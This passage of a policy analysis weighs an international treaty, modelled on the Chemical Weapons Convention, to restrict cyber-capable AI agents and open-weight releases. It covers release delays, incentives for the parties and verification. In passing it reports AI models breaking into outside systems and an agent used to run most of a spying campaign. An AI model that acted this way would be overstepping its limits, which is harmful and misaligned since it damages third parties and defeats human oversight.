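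The best public evidence on how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from AISI. In the summer of 2026, it found that GLM-5.2, released that June, was the most capable open-weight model it had tested on cyber tasks. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On practice networks that require a long chain of steps, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This is a gap of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open models.

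Those few months make a substantial difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that a model had to succeed 80 percent of the time within a budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)), and one seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

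Open models may also take longer to make the next step than the measured gap suggests. GLM-5.2 matched models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Andrew Strait, an AISI official, nevertheless thought open models might be only five to seven months behind leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). If a gap of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical on 1 September, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027.

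Some Western companies publish their models' weights, including the French company Mistral, with Large 4, and Amazon, with Ergo. But several of the strongest open models, including GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, come from China, so a release ban by Western governments alone would miss them.

### Why a schedule becomes a delay

A developer can delete a published model from its website, and Hugging Face can remove its copy, but neither can reach the copies already on other people's computers. Those copies don't spoil or run out, and nobody can recall them like a faulty batch of chemicals or have inspectors watch their destruction like that of a chemical stockpile. If somebody discovers a year later that the model belongs in Tier 2, listing it there will bind only the owners who choose to obey.

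The developer can't rely on safeguards either. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models because nobody controls access.

Sarin can stay on Schedule 1 indefinitely because governments can keep restricting the chemicals needed to make it. An AI schedule would restrict a given level of hacking ability only until someone published or stole a model that had it, or until a non-member trained one. After that, the rules would still apply to law-abiding companies but would no longer keep the ability from criminals.

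Members could lengthen the delay by banning the release of Tier 2 weights, but it would still end eventually because training gets cheaper. Suppose a model costs $170 million to train today, the cost of matching it halves every year, and nobody publishes or steals the weights of a comparable model. A group with $1 million could train its own after about seven and a half years, or in less than four if the cost halved every six months. Chip controls might add some time, especially if the group could not openly buy or rent enough computing power.

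### How much defenders gain from waiting

During the delay, software companies can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same ability. How much this helps depends on how quickly the repairs reach users. Suppose a new model can find a set of weaknesses, and owners of the affected systems remove a fixed share of the remaining ones each month. The table uses invented repair rates to show what is left when an equally capable open model appears.

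| Delay | Owners fix 20% a month | Owners fix 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 41% left | 81% left |
| 7 months | 21% left | 70% left |
| 10 months | 11% left | 60% left |

A large technology company that updates its systems automatically could gain a lot from six extra months, but a hospital with old equipment might gain very little because it may have to test each update or wait for the manufacturer. Money to replace the equipment would probably help the hospital more than a longer delay.

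Repairs also carry a risk, because attackers can compare the updated version with the old one to find the weakness that the manufacturer fixed. Capable models speed up that comparison, so owners who install updates late may be in more danger after the repair than before it. Delay therefore works best when the manufacturer can update most users within days.

Defenders benefit only if they have the better model during the delay. If a developer gives it only to a few dozen large companies, small firms and most foreign governments get no head start, although they benefit from fixes to software they share with those companies. A treaty could require developers to offer early access to the makers of widely used software in every member state. That would protect more people, but it would also create more accounts for criminals to steal.

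### Whether to restrict open releases

The main argument for restricting releases is that a government can't withdraw a dangerous open model once it is released, but can still allow a harmless one after a six-month delay. Open models are also much cheaper to run, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI warns that the shrinking gap between open and closed models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

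Open models also have benefits that access to a closed model can't fully replace. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate more easily. When commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests in July, it could use GLM-5.2 instead and keep its records on its own machines. Closed models can also become unavailable, as two leading American ones did for 18 days in June. That is a serious risk for a hospital or foreign ministry that relies on them for defence.

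Restricting releases would widen the gap between users of open and closed models. If a treaty added six months to the current lag, open models would be 10 to 13 months behind. At AISI's February pace, the best closed models would then handle tasks four to seven times as long as the best open ones. Defenders who rely on open models would be at a greater disadvantage against a spy agency with its own frontier model or a thief who had stolen one.

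A rule could limit this harm by applying only to releases that add a new danger. Members would test a model before publication and compare it with the best model already available for download. If it was no better at breaking into defended networks, its developer could publish it at once, even if it belonged in Tier 2. If it was clearly better, the developer would wait perhaps six months to publish it while defenders used it to find and repair weaknesses. Members could extend the wait if repairs were going slowly, but they would have to set a maximum, or the delay could become a permanent ban that nobody had agreed to.

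Under such a rule, Amazon could probably have released Ergo without waiting if tests had shown that it was no better at break-ins than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first open model as capable at them as GPT-6 Astra would have to wait. Delaying only the first model to reach a new level seems better than banning every capable open model, because holding back a second or third equally capable model would deprive defenders of a choice while attackers used the first. The rule would work only if the countries whose companies publish the strongest models took part. If one of them stayed out, its next release could end the waiting period for everyone else.

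## Why governments and companies would agree or refuse

A treaty with sensible tiers and capable inspectors would still need members. Governments joined the Chemical Weapons Convention because most of them gained more from it than they gave up. For AI agents, that balance of benefits and sacrifices may be harder to reproduce than the lists or the inspections.

### What members gave up and what they got

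The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids other members from having them. The United States at first wanted a similar privilege for chemical weapons. It proposed to keep 2 percent of its chemical stockpile until every country able to make such weapons had joined, and it reserved the right to retaliate with gas. President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, and negotiators agreed on a text 16 months later.

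Giving up chemical weapons was a small concession. Congress had ordered the destruction of the existing American stockpile in 1985, and few armies still valued gas, as Brown and Friedman pointed out. For most members, the main burden was paperwork and chemical plant inspections, which the industry had already helped to design.

In return, a member that suffers or fears a chemical attack can appeal to the OPCW for help under Article X. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and report within 72, and the Executive Council then decides by simple majority whether to send more aid. Members contribute money or declare what they could send, such as gas masks and medicines. A country with no chemical defences and no chemical industry gets this insurance in exchange for a declaration with nothing in it.

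Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from keeping restrictions on one another that hamper trade and other peaceful work in chemistry. Governments have never agreed on how far this obligation goes. The Australia Group, a set of mostly Western exporters, has coordinated its members' export licences since 1985, and Iran and other developing countries have long complained that its controls violate Article XI.

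An AI treaty could copy the equal duties and the emergency help, but the trade terms would be harder to copy. A country can import thiodiglycol for ink without receiving mustard gas, whereas the weights of a Tier 2 model would give it the useful product and the weapon in one file. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and the people trained under that programme ended up in weapons programmes. Instead of sharing weights, members could offer each other supervised access on the developers' servers, but the June shutdown of two American models showed foreign governments how quickly such access can end.

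### The price for each party

The United States would gain a view of Chinese training runs and a way to demand explanations after an attack. It would have to admit foreign inspectors to the companies with the most valuable secrets. Dodge and Hochberg argue that it would also get a lopsided deal. American courts would enforce the treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They would rather deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent for as long as the United States and its allies dominate the supply, which they put at five to ten years. (Claude, they note, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this estimate.)

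Dodge and Hochberg's fear that one side would comply while the other cheated has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States destroyed its stockpile while Russia kept novichok. The United States lost little because it no longer wanted chemical weapons. It would lose far more by giving up its best AI models, but much less under a treaty that let it keep the models and report them. Dodge and Hochberg also argue that smuggled chips and rented servers would make a treaty unenforceable, but the same problems weaken the export controls they favor instead.

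China would gain some protection against American models and perhaps some relief from chip controls, but it would have to expose or give up a tool that already works. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code agent to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into roughly four of them.

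A chip register might embarrass Beijing even more. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4 percent of America's and says that most of what China uses comes from smuggled or remotely accessed American chips. If that is roughly right, an honest Chinese declaration would give American prosecutors evidence. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips already in place, which Congress seems unlikely to welcome.

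Most smaller states resemble the countries that joined the Convention without a chemical industry. They face attacks by agents they can neither build nor test, and joining would require them to pass a law, run a small office and submit a yearly report. They are more likely to worry about who writes the rules. Shaw and colleagues warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. Some smaller states also have more bargaining power than their own AI industries suggest, because they host data centres full of other countries' chips.

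Leading developers have a commercial reason to want rules that bind their competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate, arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, replied that by this logic Anthropic should push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts so far lag behind (quoted in Tech Policy Press). OpenAI's own proposal, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, would have the United States lead in shaping global rules. A critique in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on preconditions that OpenAI does not state.

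These companies also have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. For a company of that size, a stolen set of weights or a month's delay could cost more than any fine in the AI laws now in force. Smaller developers complain instead that governments and large companies may settle the rules without them. In August they were unhappy that the US government had not published its framework for testing models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

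Open-weight developers would lose control over when they publish, but they might gain certainty, because a model that passed an agreed test would be safe from a sudden ban. A rule that delayed only releases with a new danger would mainly burden the developer of the strongest open model. The treaty would most need the consent of that developer, which is probably Chinese. China's government may also value free releases as a weapon in trade. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by about $589 billion in a day. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China releases models partly to damage American companies' business. Even if that was never the plan, the Chinese government has seen that a release can do such damage.

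### Two scales for dual-use technology

Some technologies may prevent arms control even when both sides want it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea by scoring 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to drones, on two scales.

Vaynman and Volpe use two scales to explain when governments can agree on inspections. The first measures how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. That depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, governments need intrusive inspections to detect cheating. The second scale, integration, measures how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology learn more about things the treaty doesn't cover. When a technology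 is both hard to distinguish and widely used, governments need intrusive inspections but would reveal too much by allowing them, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

Changes in a technology can make an arms agreement easier or harder to reach. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Moscow refused the inspectors Washington wanted. By the end of the decade the military missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so analysts could tell them apart from a distance, and the missile treaties of the 1970s needed no inspectors. With spacecraft, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons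 failed between 1978 and 1989.

The first three rows of this table follow Vaynman and Volpe's scores. They did not score AI agents, so the last row is an illustration.

| Technology | Easy to tell from civilian use? | Use by armed forces | Use in the economy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biology since 1953 | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without inspections |
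| Cyber weapons | No | Wide | Wide | Proposals but no treaty |
| AI agents | No | Wide and growing | Wide | None so far |

AI agents do badly on every measure because a new instruction is enough to turn a defender's agent into an attacker's. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face insurmountable challenges.

Vaynman and Volpe's table gives some reason to doubt that their scales alone explain which technologies are inspected. Chemicals and modern biology get the same scores, yet chemicals have the most intrusive inspections of any industry treaty and biology has none. They put chemicals in an easier category because armies had only a narrow use for them, but they score biological weapons as narrow too and still place them in the dead zone. Something outside the theory must have made a difference, and the chemical industry's willingness to be inspected is a good candidate. AI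 companies might be persuaded to accept inspections too. Armed forces are harder to persuade, because they have far more use for AI than they had for gas or germs.

Negotiators could also avoid the first scale by writing rules that don't depend on purpose, such as a duty to register every large cluster of chips. Inspectors would still see things the owner wanted to hide, so the second scale would apply in full.

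### What governments have agreed so far

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a November dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release. China's public summary did not mention such checks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By mid-November neither government had published who would staff the channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after a warning. Without a definition of a serious incident, OpenAI's late-June alert could have gone unreported under this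 arrangement too.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he described no way to check compliance (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Like the rules that cyber specialists have favoured for years, this one governs how AI is used, and a government could break it inside a command centre without anybody outside noticing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. The United States is thus discussing shared risks with China while trying to slow it down.

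The most detailed commitments come from companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company should set up four layers of control:

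1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, and that stop them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

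The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and leaves open whether laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

An outside auditor is a real step towards inspection, but the company chooses the auditor, and the accord sends the findings to the company's own board rather than to a government. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. That is an argument against relying on companies' internal controls. The board committee is supposed to stop executives from ignoring such warnings, but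 its success will depend largely on whether its members will overrule the executives they work with.

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the governments that need to agree would take part, but its declarations aren't legally binding.

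| Agreement or proposal | Like listing | Like declaring | Like inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Nothing | Warnings of serious incidents, not yet defined | Nothing |
| US-China understanding on military decisions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House accord | Names cyber, biological and chemical risks, but sets no levels | Reports to the company's board | Audits by a firm the company chooses |
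| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Nothing so far | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks, details unknown |

### Acting early or waiting for a scare

Shaw and colleagues argue in the Arms Control Association's magazine that governments can't wait until they know how to write a treaty, because restraint becomes much harder once a company has released a capability or armed forces have built it into their plans. Shaw and colleagues want developers, governments and weapons experts to shape decisions about release and military use together, before either happens. Their model is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA while those risks were still unclear. In April 2026 more than 100 people met nearby to begin something similar for AI, and the organisers plan a second conference for April 2027.

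They are concerned with nuclear and biological weapons. For hacking, part of the early period has already passed, since anyone can download GLM-5.2. Early limits would also be unusual, because governments mostly restrict weapons that at least one side already has. *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019) attributes this to secrecy. States hide their research, so they can't judge who is ahead, and by the time the leader learns that others are catching up, the technology has usually begun to emerge. Secrecy is as much of an obstacle as ever for military agents, but less of one for commercial AI, because companies publish their models' scores and outside testers compare them.

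Lewis, who writes about AI and biological weapons, thinks that calls for an international agreement are "disconnected from reality". He argues that rivals must fear the same danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that it needs a joint response, and that AI doesn't meet these conditions. In his view, China seems to believe that it can manage the risks without pausing. It might join talks just to slow the Americans down, and in conventional arms talks it carefully proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. China could do the same with compute thresholds, which can miss an efficient Chinese model such as DeepSeek-V3, but a schedule based on measured ability would be harder to rig.

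The two governments announced their dialogue less than four weeks after Lewis's article appeared, so China is more willing to talk than he supposed, though the September statements don't commit either side to a limit. The shared fear is still weak. The July attack hurt one company and killed nobody, and governments that have never suffered a worse one may not accept foreign inspectors.

Lewis also wants few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder, whereas Shaw and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say. The chemical weapons talks combined parts of both approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves in June 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. About 40 countries negotiated the treaty in Geneva, and every country could then join. Countries that joined late had little influence on the text but accepted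 it.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Either number could have left considerable doubt. If instruments had recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and one had been a bomb, three random inspections would have had a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 14 percent chance. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

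Daley mainly warns that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. Suppose inspectors ask for hourly electricity readings to spot a secret training run. A rival could use the same readings to work out when a company is about to finish a new model, so the company offers monthly totals instead. Monthly totals could hide cheating, so domestic opponents of the treaty demand more access. Better AI then lets the inspectors' governments extract secrets from the monthly totals too, and the company wants to share even less.

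The chemical weapons treaty's negotiators faced a milder version of this problem and compromised on how much plants reveal and how often inspectors visit. Members could tolerate the remaining doubt because a hidden stock of gas would not have decided a war. They may tolerate less doubt about AI. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because it ended American, Soviet and British tests in the air even though it covered only what the parties could check. An AI agreement that covered large training runs but left out military agents would be similarly incomplete and might still be worth signing.

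Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no cap on what they build. This appeals to a government that fears surprise, but not to one that expects a small lead to become permanent, since a warning would only help its rival respond.

### Whether rivals must be equals

Mahmood argues in a column that no leading country has ever signed away its advantage in a bilateral treaty on strategic arms. In every case, either the two countries were already roughly equal or the weaker one settled for less because it could not win. Mahmood reports that some in Washington therefore want to extend the American lead over China from an estimated 6 to 12 months to as much as two years before negotiating, so that Beijing would accept a deal for fear of a worse one later.

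The record is more mixed for treaties with more than two members. Under the naval treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit on its battleships at three-fifths of the American and British totals, but in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving. Unequal rivals can therefore agree, though the weaker one may not stay. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposed the same duties on countries with tens of thousands of tonnes of nerve agent and mustard gas as on countries with none. Even equality between rivals may not be enough for an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe accept that China may refuse arms control until it catches up, but they expect a technology in the dead zone to prevent an agreement even after it does.

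Waiting for a two-year lead also has a drawback that Mahmood doesn't account for. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold in two years. The United States might then negotiate from a stronger position, but the agents would be far more dangerous, and some would probably be available to download before the talks began.
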